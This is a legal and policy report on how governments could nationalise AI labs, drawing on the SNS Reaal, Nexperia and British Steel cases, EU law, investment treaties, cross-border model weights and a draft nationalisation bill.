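The Energy Security Act does not cover AI labs, but foreign trade law is not limited to energy. If the owner of a German lab such as Black Forest Labs tried to transfer it to a buyer who threatened national security, ministers could block the deal, and the first Gazprom order suggests they might also appoint a trustee. To take over a solvent lab permanently, the government would need a new statute or a willing seller.

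### SNS Reaal and the offer of nothing

SNS Reaal was a Dutch banking and insurance group that had lost heavily on property loans. The central bank gave it until the evening of 31 January 2013 to find new capital, but it failed to do so. The next day the finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, expropriated its shares and its subordinated bonds, which are debts that a bank repays only after its ordinary creditors. He used a 2012 law that allows expropriation when a financial company's condition seriously and immediately threatens the stability of the financial system.

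The law gave investors ten days to appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which then had to rule quickly. On 25 February the court upheld the expropriation of the shares and bonds but rejected the minister's attempt to expropriate investors' possible damages claims as well. Some investors complained to the European Court of Human Rights that ten days was too short. It rejected their complaint in 2015, finding that the need for a quick decision justified the deadline and that the investors had still managed to present their case.

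Payment took much longer. In March 2013 the minister offered nothing for either the shares or the bonds, arguing that SNS Reaal would otherwise have gone bankrupt and left these investors with nothing. But Dutch law requires full compensation, and the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears company disputes, sets the amount itself. In July 2013 it found that the minister had not justified the offer and decided to appoint experts.

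In February 2021 the chamber set the total compensation at about €805 million plus interest. The money went to holders of subordinated bonds, and the shareholders received nothing. The Supreme Court largely upheld the result in 2023, ten years after the takeover.

The minister valued the shares correctly but set the value of the bonds far too low. A bank's shares can be worthless while its assets still cover part of its subordinated debt, so a valuer has to assess each class of shares and debt separately. The Dutch judges could reject the minister's prediction of what would have happened without nationalisation and replace his figure with their own, which the tribunal in the Northern Rock case could not do.

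### Nexperia: blocking decisions without taking shares

Nexperia, which British ministers forced to sell its plant in Newport, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, gave Nexperia an order under the Goods Availability Act. The Act's main condition is that a minister must consider the order necessary to keep goods available in preparation for emergencies, as quoted in a question published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament. Unlike British emergency regulations, the Act does not require an emergency to have begun or to be close. The government had not used the Act since 1952, according to the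 Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

In a letter to parliament, the minister accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company he controlled outside the group (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). The minister also said there were plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had been moved. The order let the state block decisions that could harm production, know-how or the company's survival. For a year, Nexperia could not move parts of its business, dismiss executives or take major strategic decisions without approval (Saha, *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*, 2025). Ordinary production was to continue.

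Karremans said his intervention at Nexperia was not a takeover, and legally he was right, because Wingtech kept its shares. The 2025 Act gave British ministers more power over British Steel than he had over Nexperia, because it let them run the plant themselves.

The day after the order, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber to investigate the company's management. The chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a casting vote, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. The government called this case "completely separate" from its order, and the two measures had different legal grounds. But Karremans (2025), in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia*, told parliament that the state had joined the case and supported the directors, partly because suspending Zhang would make the board more likely to cooperate with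 the order.

China responded on 4 October with export controls on Nexperia's Chinese plants, which cut and package chips made in Europe. Some customers ran short of chips and had to stop production. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after China began to allow exports again, but Nexperia still had to report any movement of equipment or knowledge between its sites. In December he said the government was keeping the order in reserve because a court protects the company's interest, which may differ from the public's. The order's one-year term ended in September 2026, and the government does not appear to have announced a renewal.

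The court case continued without the order. In February 2026 the chamber found valid reasons to doubt Nexperia's earlier management and ordered an investigation, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026). In June an advocate general, an independent legal adviser to the Supreme Court, concluded that the chamber had correct legal grounds for its actions in October 2025 (Drimble's *Advocaat-generaal* (2026)). The Supreme Court does not appear to have published its ruling by early December.

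Wingtech sued in the Chinese city of Dongguan, seeking 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia. The court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related equipment maker, along with their shares in five Chinese subsidiaries. On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Breaches could cost Wingtech up to €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no effect in China.

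The same ruling lets the court-appointed officials ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials have proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials reply that they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake and are not preparing to sell a majority. If they sold a majority against Wingtech's wishes, Wingtech would lose control without the state using a nationalisation law or paying compensation. Whether it also lost value would depend on the price the new investors paid.

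Karremans treated know-how and intellectual property as means of production under the Act, so a future minister could try to use a similar order to stop a Dutch AI lab from moving its weights abroad. The lab could argue that weights are not "goods" whose supply an emergency would threaten. A Dutch law on screening takeovers is also due to cover specific AI technologies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). But like its British equivalent, it applies only when someone acquires control or significant influence.

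The order depended on Nexperia's Dutch head office, which controlled the group's foreign subsidiaries. The order did not work in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reported that the company lost actual control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025. A similar order to the Dutch office of an American lab would not give the Dutch government control of the parent company, because that office has no power over its parent.

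### Speed, payment and court control

| Route | Speed | Payment | Court control |
|---|---|---|---|
| German expropriation | Months if parliament must first pass a statute | Fair balance, often market value | Constitutional Court on the statute, ordinary courts on the amount |
| German socialisation | Untested | Same rule, possibly well below market value | Same courts |
| German energy trusteeship | Immediate | No purchase price, since the owner keeps the shares | Federal Administrative Court |
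| Purchase by agreement (Uniper) | Three months from agreement to completion | Negotiated | Little, because the owner consents |
| Dutch bank expropriation | One day | Full compensation, after eight years for SNS Reaal | Council of State on the taking, Enterprise Chamber on the amount |
| Dutch goods order | Immediate | No purchase price | Administrative courts |

The quick routes all relied on existing laws, so a government that started drafting only when a lab became dangerous would act more slowly. Germany or the Netherlands could pass a trusteeship law for AI in advance, as Germany did for energy, and decide about ownership later. The owner would then have little time to move the weights, and the courts could review the order while the state held the lab. But trusteeship works best when the trustee mainly has to keep an existing business going. A lab needs large new investments to stay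 competitive, and neither the owner nor a lender has much reason to provide them while a regulator holds the voting rights.

### How far EU law leaves ownership to the states

Article 345 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that the treaties do not prejudice national rules on the system of property ownership. Member states can therefore choose public or private ownership, but they must still comply with the rest of EU law. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), an Italian shareholder had refused to pay a small electricity bill in protest at the nationalisation of the power industry. The Court of Justice established that EU law takes precedence over conflicting national law, though it did not reverse the nationalisation.

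The court explained the limits of Article 345 in *Essent* (2013). Dutch law prohibited private investors from owning the companies that ran the electricity and gas networks, and stopped those companies from belonging to the same group as energy suppliers. Essent and other energy companies challenged these rules. The court held that Article 345 allowed the Netherlands to keep the networks in public ownership, but that the ban on private ownership still restricted the free movement of capital, because investors from other member states could not buy shares. The Netherlands therefore had to justify the ban by showing that it served a public interest and was proportionate. The court accepted that the reasons for choosing public ownership could count as part of the justification, and left the final decision to the Dutch courts.

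If France took over Mistral, the Dutch company ASML could argue on the same basis that it had lost an investment protected by EU law. France could reply that Article 345 lets it choose state ownership, and that it needed the lab for national security, which would probably be a legitimate aim. A wish to collect the lab's profits, even to give the public a dividend from AI, would be a much weaker justification, because the Court of Justice does not accept purely economic aims as grounds for restricting free movement.

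Article 17 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires "fair compensation being paid in good time" when the state takes property, and expressly protects intellectual property. The Charter binds member states only when they act within the scope of EU law, which includes restricting free movement. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for cancelling certain rights to use farmland, many held by investors from other member states, without a scheme to compensate the holders. Where the Charter applies, the owner can ask a national judge to set the offending law aside, which the Strasbourg court cannot do.

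### Putting new money into the company

State aid is help from public funds that favours particular businesses and could distort competition and trade between member states. A government generally has to notify the European Commission of planned aid and wait for approval before paying it. The Commission can order a company, even a state-owned one, to repay unlawful aid with interest.

A takeover can involve aid to the seller or to the company. If the state pays more than the shares are worth, the former owners may have received aid. If the state later puts money into the company, the Commission asks whether a private investor in the same position would have done so on the same terms. Suppose France nationalises Valbrune, the imaginary pump maker from the previous section, and then pays €200 million for new shares for which a private investor would have paid only €150 million. The other €50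 million is aid. If no private investor would have bought the shares at any price, the whole €200 million may be aid.

The Commission can attach conditions when it approves aid. Article 345 let Germany own Uniper, but when the Commission approved up to €34.5 billion in aid for the company in December 2022, Germany had to promise to reduce its stake to no more than 25% plus one share by the end of 2028. Uniper also had to sell parts of its business.

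An AI lab would need new money more regularly than most nationalised companies. Mistral raised €3 billion in its last funding round. As long as private investors buy the same shares at the same time and price as the state, this is good evidence that the state is acting like an investor. Complete nationalisation would remove that evidence, and France would have to show from a business plan that it could expect a commercial return. This would be difficult if it had taken over the lab to slow its research or give its models away.

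France could instead ask the Commission to approve the money as research aid, which can cover all the costs of fundamental research but normally only 25% of the costs of experimental development, with increases in some cases. Training a model for sale might well count as experimental development. France could also rely on Article 346, which exempts measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security interests and that concern the production of or trade in weapons and other war material. A model built only for the armed forces might qualify. A general-purpose model that also has civilian uses would be hard to describe as war material, and measures taken under the exemption must not distort competition in products that are not meant specifically for military use.

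## Foreign owners and assets held abroad

A foreign owner of a nationalised company can have legal rights that a domestic owner lacks. International law sets a standard of compensation for foreign owners, and an investment treaty may let them take the state to arbitration instead of relying on the state's own courts. A foreign owner may also keep part of the business in countries where the nationalising law has no force. Both points matter for Google DeepMind, which has an American parent.

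### The international standard of payment

Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 requires a state that takes property to respect the general principles of international law, but the European Court of Human Rights has held that only foreigners can rely on those principles. In *James* and *Lithgow*, the court relied on the drafting history and also reasoned that foreigners usually cannot vote for the legislature that takes their property, and that a state can fairly ask its own nationals to bear more of the burden of a public policy.

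The best-known account of what those principles require comes from a dispute between the United States and Mexico over land and oil businesses that Mexico had taken from American owners. In 1938 the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, wrote that no government could expropriate private property without "prompt, adequate and effective compensation". Prompt means without undue delay, adequate usually means full market value, and effective means money that the owner can use and take out of the country. A foreign owner of a British shipbuilder could have argued that a payment based on 1974 share prices was not adequate in 1977.

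States have never universally accepted Hull's standard. Mexico replied that foreigners were entitled only to the same treatment as Mexicans. In 1962 the United Nations General Assembly called for "appropriate" compensation, and in 1974 it adopted a charter that left the amount largely to the nationalising state's own law. Britain supported Hull's standard and argued for a similar one after Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951.

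Many investment treaties have since adopted the formula. Calamita (2009), in *The British Bank Nationalizations*, concludes that both the Convention and Britain's treaties require states to pay foreigners market value. Other lawyers object that repeating a promise in treaties does not show that states feel bound by it when no treaty applies. The objection has some force, because states would have less reason to put the promise in treaties if it already applied to everyone. Two dissenting judges in the "Budweiser" trade mark case said that the Convention's phrase includes Hull's standard, but the court did not decide the point.

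Calamita applied the standard to the bank nationalisations of 2008. Northern Rock's large foreign shareholders seem to have included UBS of Switzerland, Toronto Dominion of Canada and Bank of America. Calamita thinks the compensation scheme fell short of what Britain owed such investors. Market value normally means what a buyer would pay for the business as it is, but the valuation assumptions for Northern Rock ruled that out. The government could argue, as it did in the British courts, that shareholders had no right to the state's support. Judges weighing fairness under the Convention accepted that argument, but arbitrators applying a treaty that simply requires market value might find it less persuasive.

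No foreign shareholder appears to have tested this in a treaty claim. Britain had 91 investment treaties in force in mid-2007, but none with Switzerland, Canada or the United States.

### Jingye's claim over British Steel

Jingye does have treaty protection. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement concerning the Promotion and Reciprocal Protection of Investments* (1986) lets Britain nationalise a Chinese investment only for a public purpose related to Britain's internal needs, and only if it pays "reasonable compensation". The compensation must equal the investment's "real value" immediately before the expropriation or before the public learned it was coming. Britain must also add interest, pay without undue delay, and let the investor take the money out of the country.

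The treaty also entitles the investor to a prompt, independent review of the valuation. The compensation regulations for British Steel will therefore have to let Jingye challenge the valuer's figure. Any valuation assumptions in the regulations that push the figure below the real value could breach the treaty, even if they are valid in British law.

Ministers took British Steel's property and left Jingye with the shares, which would make it hard for Jingye to claim in its own name at the European Court of Human Rights. But Britain's investment treaty with China expressly protects Chinese shareholders when Britain expropriates a British company's assets, and they can go to arbitration themselves.

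Jingye began consultations under the treaty before the nationalisation Act had passed, according to Caixin's *Chinese Owner of British Steel Seeks Compensation From U.K. After State Takeover* (2026). Jingye had bought British Steel for £70 million and says it invested £1.2 billion. In May it was reportedly asking for about £1 billion while the government was offering less than £100 million, and officials disputed part of the investment figure (SteelOrbis' *UK government and Jingye at odds over British Steel compensation* (2026)).

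After the transfer, Jingye (2026) demanded "prompt, adequate and effective compensation" for all its losses and reserved the right to start arbitration. It complained that the government had refused reasonable compensation on the grounds that British Steel had "no value". It also threatened legal action against officials and British Steel's managers over the "hasty takeover", which it said was made without preparation or an operating plan.

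The government has responded cautiously in public. McDougall told MPs that the owner's nationality was not the reason for the takeover (Westminster Brief). A spokeswoman said that talks with Jingye had not produced a deal that offered value to the taxpayer (Young (2026), in *Jingye demands payout as Beijing turns on UK over British Steel*). The business department promised to comply with Britain's international obligations, but qualified its reference to compensation with the words "if any, is payable" (BBC, *UK signals it may block payout to British Steel owner*).

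On 25 August Jingye (2026) repeated its demand and said it would use "all necessary legal avenues". It does not appear to have started arbitration by early December. Under the treaty, an investor must wait six months after giving written notice of a dispute before starting arbitration. If Jingye gave notice in early June, that period ends in early December, but Britain could argue that the period for the July transfer runs until January 2027. If the two sides cannot agree on a tribunal within a further three months, the arbitration rules of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law apply.

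Jingye also has to fit its case within a narrow arbitration clause, which covers only disputes about "an amount of compensation". Wolters Kluwer's *The British Steel Takeover and the UK-China Bilateral Investment Treaty* discussed this clause when ministers controlled the plant but did not yet own it. Tribunals hearing claims against Peru and Yemen read similar clauses broadly and decided that their jurisdiction included whether an expropriation had happened, while tribunals hearing claims against Mongolia and China left that question to the domestic courts. Jingye may be in a stronger position than the investors who lost against Mongolia and China, because the dispute articles in their treaties gave domestic courts a role and the one in the UK-China treaty does not. Britain could reply that another article of the treaty entitles investors to have a British court or other independent authority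 review their case.

The July transfer reduced this obstacle, since Britain cannot deny that it has nationalised the business. The clause could still prevent Jingye from claiming separately for the 15 months when ministers ran the plant. It could also exclude the complaint that Britain broke a promise to help pay for cleaner furnaces, because that complaint is not about compensation for expropriation.

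The treaty with China does not contain the phrase "prompt, adequate and effective", and Calamita considers it an open question whether "real value" always means market value. But the treaty has a most-favoured-nation clause, which requires Britain to treat Chinese investments at least as well as those from any third country. Britain has promised Hull's standard to investors from many other countries, including the United Arab Emirates. In *CME v. Czech Republic* (2003), a tribunal relied partly on such a clause to give a Dutch investor the "fair market value" that the Czech Republic had promised American investors. Jingye could likewise argue that the clause in the Chinese treaty entitles it to Hull's standard.

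Even at full market value, the payment might be small. If the tribunal valued British Steel just before ministers took control in April 2025, it would be valuing a steelworks whose owner was preparing to close it. If it chose a date in 2026, Britain would say that any remaining value came from public money. It had spent £377 million by the end of January. Jingye could not answer either point by citing its own spending, because the treaty protects an investment's value, not its cost. Its better argument is that the land and the rolling mills on Teesside would have been worth something to a buyer even if the blast furnaces were losing money.

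Britain could not avoid the claim by leaving the treaty, because it would have to give a year's notice and existing investments would stay protected for another 15 years. An arbitration award is also easier to enforce than a Strasbourg judgment, because more than 170 states have agreed under a 1958 convention to enforce foreign awards in their courts. Jingye could ask those courts to seize the British government's commercial property, though not embassies or warships.

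### Alphabet has no treaty of its own

The United Kingdom and the United States have no modern investment treaty. Britain signed most of its investment treaties with developing countries that wanted British capital, and relied on the courts to protect investors in rich countries. The trade and technology deals that London and Washington announced in 2025 do not let investors take either state to arbitration. If Britain nationalised DeepMind, Alphabet would therefore have to bring any claim in the British courts first.

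Alphabet might not count as a foreign owner in the Strasbourg court. If Parliament took DeepMind Technologies, the direct victim would be its English parent, DeepMind Holdings, which the Convention's reference to international law might not protect. Alphabet would have to persuade the judges to disregard the English company and treat its American owner as the victim, which the court does only in limited circumstances. If Parliament took DeepMind Holdings instead, the victim would be whichever Alphabet company owns its shares, and a foreign company could rely on that reference directly. A government that wanted to limit its legal risk would take DeepMind Technologies, although it might get less.

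The American government would have a similar problem if it brought a claim on Alphabet's behalf. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice held that Belgium could not claim for Belgian shareholders when Spain had allegedly harmed a Canadian company. Normally only the company's own state could claim, and in this case that state would be Britain. The United States stopped accepting the court's general jurisdiction in 1986, so it would probably also need Britain's consent to bring the case.

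France, Germany and the Netherlands have older treaties with the United States that protect property, but only governments can bring claims under them. Such cases can be slow. The mayor of Palermo requisitioned an electronics factory owned by the American company Raytheon in 1968, and the International Court of Justice did not rule on the American claim until 1989, when it found in Italy's favour.

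If France nationalised Mistral, the remedies open to the company's shareholders would depend on their nationality. Samsung could rely on a treaty between France and South Korea. ASML, which is Dutch, could rely on EU law, but the Court of Justice has ruled out treaty arbitration between EU investors and EU states. American shareholders would need the US government to act for them.

### Claims through a company in a third country

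An investor whose home country has no investment treaty with the host country can sometimes gain protection by owning its business through a company in a country that does. The treaty with China, like many others, defines a company's nationality by where it is registered, so it can cover a company whose real owners live elsewhere.

A pending case may show how far this works against Britain. In August 2025 a Singapore company, Woodhouse Investment, and its British subsidiary, West Cumbria Mining, brought a claim under Britain's 1975 treaty with Singapore. A court had quashed the approval for their planned coal mine because of its effect on the climate, and they argue that Britain unlawfully deprived them of their investment (IISD's *The United Kingdom faces its First ISDS Arbitration* (2026)). Woodhouse belongs to a fund in the Cayman Islands, a British territory, according to Legal Metals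 & Minerals News' *WCM vs UK*. The claim is the first against Britain at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. In March 2026 the tribunal was still dealing with document disclosure (ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2026)).

British utilities used the same idea in 2019, when the Labour Party was promising to nationalise the energy networks and let Parliament set the price. Before the December election, National Grid moved its British businesses under companies in Luxembourg and Hong Kong, and SSE used a Swiss company. At the time, a multilateral energy treaty protected investors from Luxembourg and Switzerland. Britain's treaty with Hong Kong covers any kind of business and requires compensation at its "real value", according to the text from the Hong Kong Department of Justice. Labour lost the election, so no tribunal decided whether the moves had worked.

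The utilities might not have won a treaty claim over Labour's 2019 nationalisation plans. Tribunals can reject a claim if the investor reorganised mainly to gain a treaty's protection in a dispute it already expected. Philip Morris moved its Australian cigarette business under a Hong Kong company after Australia had announced its plain packaging law, and in 2015 a tribunal dismissed its claim as an abuse of rights. The utilities had a better case than Philip Morris because Labour's plans were still only election promises, but they had plainly moved in response to those plans.

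Alphabet could put a Singapore company between itself and DeepMind Holdings today, when no government is proposing nationalisation, and would probably have a sound claim if DeepMind were nationalised years later. Restructuring after ministers had published a bill would probably be too late.

### Pressure between governments

Alphabet may not need a treaty's protection if the American government is willing to retaliate. Under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the government can impose tariffs when another country's unreasonable or discriminatory acts burden American commerce. It could also restrict exports of the advanced chips that a nationalised lab would need. It used technology as leverage against Britain in December 2025, when it paused a technology agreement because it was unhappy with progress in trade talks.

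China has also put pressure on Britain over British Steel. Its commerce ministry called the takeover "a severe blow" to Chinese companies' confidence in investing in Britain, Young reports. Its foreign ministry warned that the matter would affect how Chinese investors saw Britain, according to Semafor's *British Steel saga dents UK-China ties* (2026). China only issued statements in this case, whereas it imposed export controls in the Nexperia dispute. The Dutch minister suspended the Nexperia order less than seven weeks after those controls began, when an arbitration would barely have started.

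Pressure of this kind does not depend on whether the nationalisation was lawful. A British government that paid Alphabet full market value for DeepMind would have a good legal defence, but it could still face tariffs if the American president wanted the company to stay American-owned.

### What foreign courts will recognise

A nationalisation can have effects abroad, but courts treat shares differently from other property. The main British authority is *Williams & Humbert v W & H Trade Marks (Jersey)* (1986), which arose from Spain's takeover of Rumasa. The Ruiz-Mateos family owned Rumasa, a Spanish group of hundreds of companies, including many banks. In February 1983 the Spanish government expropriated Rumasa's shares by decree because it feared the group would collapse.

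One of Rumasa's businesses was Williams & Humbert, an English company that sold Dry Sack sherry. Some years before the Spanish state took control of the company, the family had transferred the Dry Sack trade marks to a Jersey company it controlled. Under state control, Williams & Humbert sued in England to get the trade marks back, alleging that the transfer had been improper. A Spanish bank from the group also sued to recover money. The family replied that English courts do not enforce another state's confiscations, and that Spain was using the companies to enforce its confiscation indirectly.

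The House of Lords rejected that defence. Spain had taken shares in Spanish companies, and its decree had already been fully carried out in Spain. Williams & Humbert was the same English company under new control, and its claim to its trade marks had not changed. The English court could therefore help the company recover its own property without helping Spain to confiscate anything.

The result is different when a state tries to take property in another country directly. In *Peer International v Termidor* (2003), the Court of Appeal refused to give effect to a 1960 Cuban law that was meant to transfer the British copyrights in some Cuban songs, because the copyrights were property in Britain, which Cuba had no power to transfer. If Spain's decree had listed the Dry Sack trade marks in Britain as Spanish state property, it would have failed for the same reason.

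American courts also distinguish between property inside the country that seizes it and property in the United States. In *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964), the Supreme Court applied the "act of state" doctrine and refused to judge Cuba's seizure of sugar inside Cuba, even if the seizure had broken international law. Congress soon responded by telling the courts to decide such cases in many circumstances. The doctrine does not require American courts to extend a foreign seizure to property in the United States. In 1965 a federal appeals court refused to give Iraq the money and shares that its murdered king had held through New York banks. The court said it would give effect to such a seizure only if it was consistent with American law and policy, and confiscation without compensation was not.

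This gives a nationalising government a practical reason to pay well. An American judge is much more likely to cooperate with a British takeover if the government has paid Alphabet a fair price for its shares than if it has valued them at nil.

Alphabet might also sue Britain in the United States. A 1976 American law removes a foreign state's immunity in some cases about property taken in violation of international law, for example when a state company that holds the property does business in America. A nationalised lab that sold its models to American customers might meet that condition. American courts generally do not treat a state's seizure of its own nationals' property as a violation, which would be a problem for DeepMind Holdings, a British company. But Alphabet would rely on a 2018 appeals court ruling about Venezuela's seizure of drilling rigs from an American group's local subsidiary.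 The court rejected the subsidiary's claim but let the American parent sue for the loss of its whole Venezuelan business.

### A model with copies in three countries

No court appears to have applied these rules to model weights. Suppose Larkwell, an imaginary English lab with an American parent, has trained a model. One copy of the weights is on Larkwell's servers in Slough, another is with a cloud company in Frankfurt, and the parent has a third in Iowa.

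If Larkwell owns the rights to the model and Britain takes its shares, the new board controls the Slough copy at once. It can also ask the cloud company for the Frankfurt copy, because Larkwell is still the customer. The Iowa copy is harder to get. Larkwell could sue its former parent there for holding on to its trade secret, and *Williams & Humbert* suggests a court should treat this as an ordinary claim by a company for what it owns. But the parent would probably have a licence to use the model. A British Act could cancel the licence in British law, but an American judge could decide that the cancellation had no effect in Iowa.

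If Britain paid nothing, a German court could also leave the parent in control of the Frankfurt copy, even after a valid share transfer in England. It could apply a rule that West German courts used after the Second World War for many companies whose shares eastern European states had confiscated without compensation. The courts treated each company's West German assets as belonging to a separate remainder of the company, which the old shareholders still owned.

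Suppose Britain uses a property transfer, and its regulations list "all copies of the weights, wherever held". The Slough copy would pass to the state. In Germany and the United States, the state would be in the same position as Cuba with its songs. The state could require the old Larkwell to sign the foreign copies over, as the steel Act does for property abroad. But if the parent still owned Larkwell, it could replace the directors with people outside Britain who would refuse. A share transfer is therefore better for a lab with important assets abroad, while a property transfer is better for leaving debts behind.

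Both methods give the state much less if the American parent owns the rights and Larkwell only did the research under contract. DeepMind's accounts do not rule out this arrangement. Parliament could still take the file in Slough and any British rights in it, but the parent would keep its rights in other countries. The parent could ask an American court to stop the state's company from selling access to the model in the United States, and that company could not rely on immunity in an ordinary commercial dispute.

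It is also unclear exactly what a law would transfer. Copyright exists separately in each country, and lawyers disagree about whether it protects weights, since a training process, not a human author, produces the numbers. A trade secret has no obvious location. English courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat information as property, and although a 2025 Act made it easier for digital assets to qualify, it did not settle whether a file that anyone can copy does. A carefully drafted law would transfer the servers, the files, every right in them, and the contracts that give access to other copies, so that it did not depend on a single legal category.

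An English court could also give orders to people instead of deciding who owned the file. It could order Larkwell's former directors in London to hand over a copy stored in Iowa, and punish them for contempt if they refused. It could fine an American parent with offices in Britain, but the parent might prefer to pay, and American law might forbid it to comply. In January 2025 the American government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It withdrew the rule that May but could issue another as soon as a British bill appeared.

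## What a state would obtain by taking over an AI lab

On the day British Steel passed into state ownership in July 2026, a Liberal Democrat MP warned the Commons that "owning a steel company is not the same as having steel capability", according to Westminster Brief. British engineering firms needed specialist steels that the company did not make. The warning applies more strongly to AI labs, because a steelworks includes its own furnaces, while a lab may rent its chips, use its parent company's software and rely on researchers who can resign.

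### Rewriting the steel Act for AI

Ministers told MPs that they had modelled the steel bill on the Banking Act 2009, as Parallel Parliament's *All 3 contributions to the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill 2026-27* (2026) records. Officials drafting an AI bill would probably start from the steel Act. The clauses below are this report's own draft, based on the steel Act, and no government has proposed them.

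> Clause 1. An "AI undertaking" is a business that trains a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁵ calculations, or any company in the same group that employs the model's developers or holds its weights.

The EU's AI Act uses the same number to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Training most language models takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Suppose Larkwell, the imaginary English lab from the previous section, trains a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, so ministers could nationalise Larkwell.

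A lab could deliberately stay below the threshold. It could also improve a model someone else has published, using far less computing, and the result might be more dangerous than a model that used twice the threshold inefficiently.

The definition also catches too much, because a company qualifies even if AI is a small part of its business. When MPs raised this problem about steel, the minister Chris McDonald replied that few companies run both a large steelmaking operation and a large unrelated business. That answer would not work for AI, since Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all train large models alongside much bigger businesses. Limiting the clause to companies "predominantly" in AI would exempt all four. It would also encourage companies to reorganise themselves to fail the test, as a minister told the Lords about steel (the speech is in Westminster Brief). A better solution is to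 keep the wide definition but let ministers take only what the AI business uses.

The words about other companies in the group are meant to cover cases like DeepMind. Without them, DeepMind Technologies might not be covered, because another Alphabet company ran the training.

Parliament could define the companies by what their models can do, which better matches the concerns of a government worried about safety. But capabilities change faster than statutes. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack on a company's network. Over 18 months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. A threshold set at the start of that period would soon have covered many more models.

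Woodward and Rogoyski also describe British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish the weights. It completed a 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. If the law covered every company holding a model that succeeded even once in ten attempts, it would cover any British firm that downloaded Kimi K3. Officials would also need the lab's cooperation to test the capabilities of a secret model.

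Naming the companies would be the most certain method, but it could make the bill hybrid and add months of hearings. A named company could also move its weights to a sister company that the law did not name.

> Clause 2. Ministers may use the transfer powers only if they consider it necessary (a) to prevent a model from causing serious harm to life or national security, or (b) to keep a model available to public services or the armed forces when those users could not replace it in time.

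McDonald defended the steel bill's open-ended public interest test by saying there might be a good reason to intervene that its examples did not cover. Clause 2 has a closed list instead, because AI companies are so varied that an open test would expose a large part of the economy to nationalisation.

The closed list leaves out the argument that a few AI companies have too much economic power, so a government that wanted a takeover for that reason would have to add it to the list. Ground (b) may still be too wide. For example, a hospital that had built its appointments system around one chatbot might struggle to replace the chatbot quickly, and the supplier would then qualify for nationalisation.

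MPs considered making ministers explain their reasons to Parliament before using the steel powers, according to Westminster Brief. The same rule for AI labs would warn a lab's owner of the takeover in advance, so the law could instead require the explanation on the day of the transfer.

> Clause 3. The property that ministers may transfer includes every copy and version of a model's weights; the code, data and records that the business needs to run, test and retrain the model; and the passwords and encryption keys that control access to them.

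The weights are useless without software that loads them and runs them on particular chips. Earlier saved versions of the weights let engineers resume training or undo a mistake. Test records show which dangerous capabilities the lab has already found.

The word "retrain" makes the clause very broad. Retraining one of Google's Gemini models would need much of the software that runs Google's data centres, and perhaps data from services such as YouTube. Ministers could then take systems that Google also uses for search. Without that word, the state would get a model it could run but not rebuild. The clause also covers customers' private conversations if the lab uses them for testing, so the law would need separate rules to protect them. No wording could transfer what researchers remember about failed experiments.

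> Clause 4. For two years, companies in the former group must, for a reasonable payment, keep supplying the computing, software, data and staff that the business used in the six months before the transfer. Ministers may order the business to stop training or running any model.

Clause 4 adapts the steel bill's continuity obligations, which required former group companies to supply what the business needed to operate effectively. That standard is hard to apply to a lab, which needs more computing for each new generation of models. If operating effectively meant keeping up with competitors, Google would have to supply the computing for a state-owned rival's next model. Clause 4 avoids this by holding supplies at their past level, so the lab could continue serving its existing models but would fall behind on new ones.

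The power to stop training has no equivalent in the steel Act. A government that took over a lab for safety reasons might need to stop a model on the first day. But stopping it would cut off any hospital or army unit that relied on it, so the two grounds in clause 2 could conflict if ministers used both.

### What each method would capture

The choice between taking the shares and taking the property affects each part of the lab differently. The table applies to a British company that owned its assets before nationalisation.

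| Part of the lab | Share transfer | Property transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Stay with the company | Pass to the state if the regulations list them and the rights in them |
| Data licences | Continue, unless they cover only members of the old group | Pass if the law overrides limits on transfer |
| Patents and trade secrets | Stay with the company | British patents pass; foreign ones need steps abroad |
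| Chips | Stay, along with any loans secured on them | Pass, without the loans if the regulations say so |
| Cloud and customer contracts | Continue if the law disables change-of-control clauses | Pass if the law overrides the other side's right to refuse |
| Staff | Keep the same employer | Move to the new employer but can object |

A share transfer is simpler for almost everything in the table, because a lab's assets depend on one another. A property transfer that took the weights but missed a software licence could leave the state with a model it could not lawfully run, and the old company would have no reason to point out the omission. However, a share transfer also brings with it any lawsuits against the lab, and copyright owners have sued many AI developers over training data.

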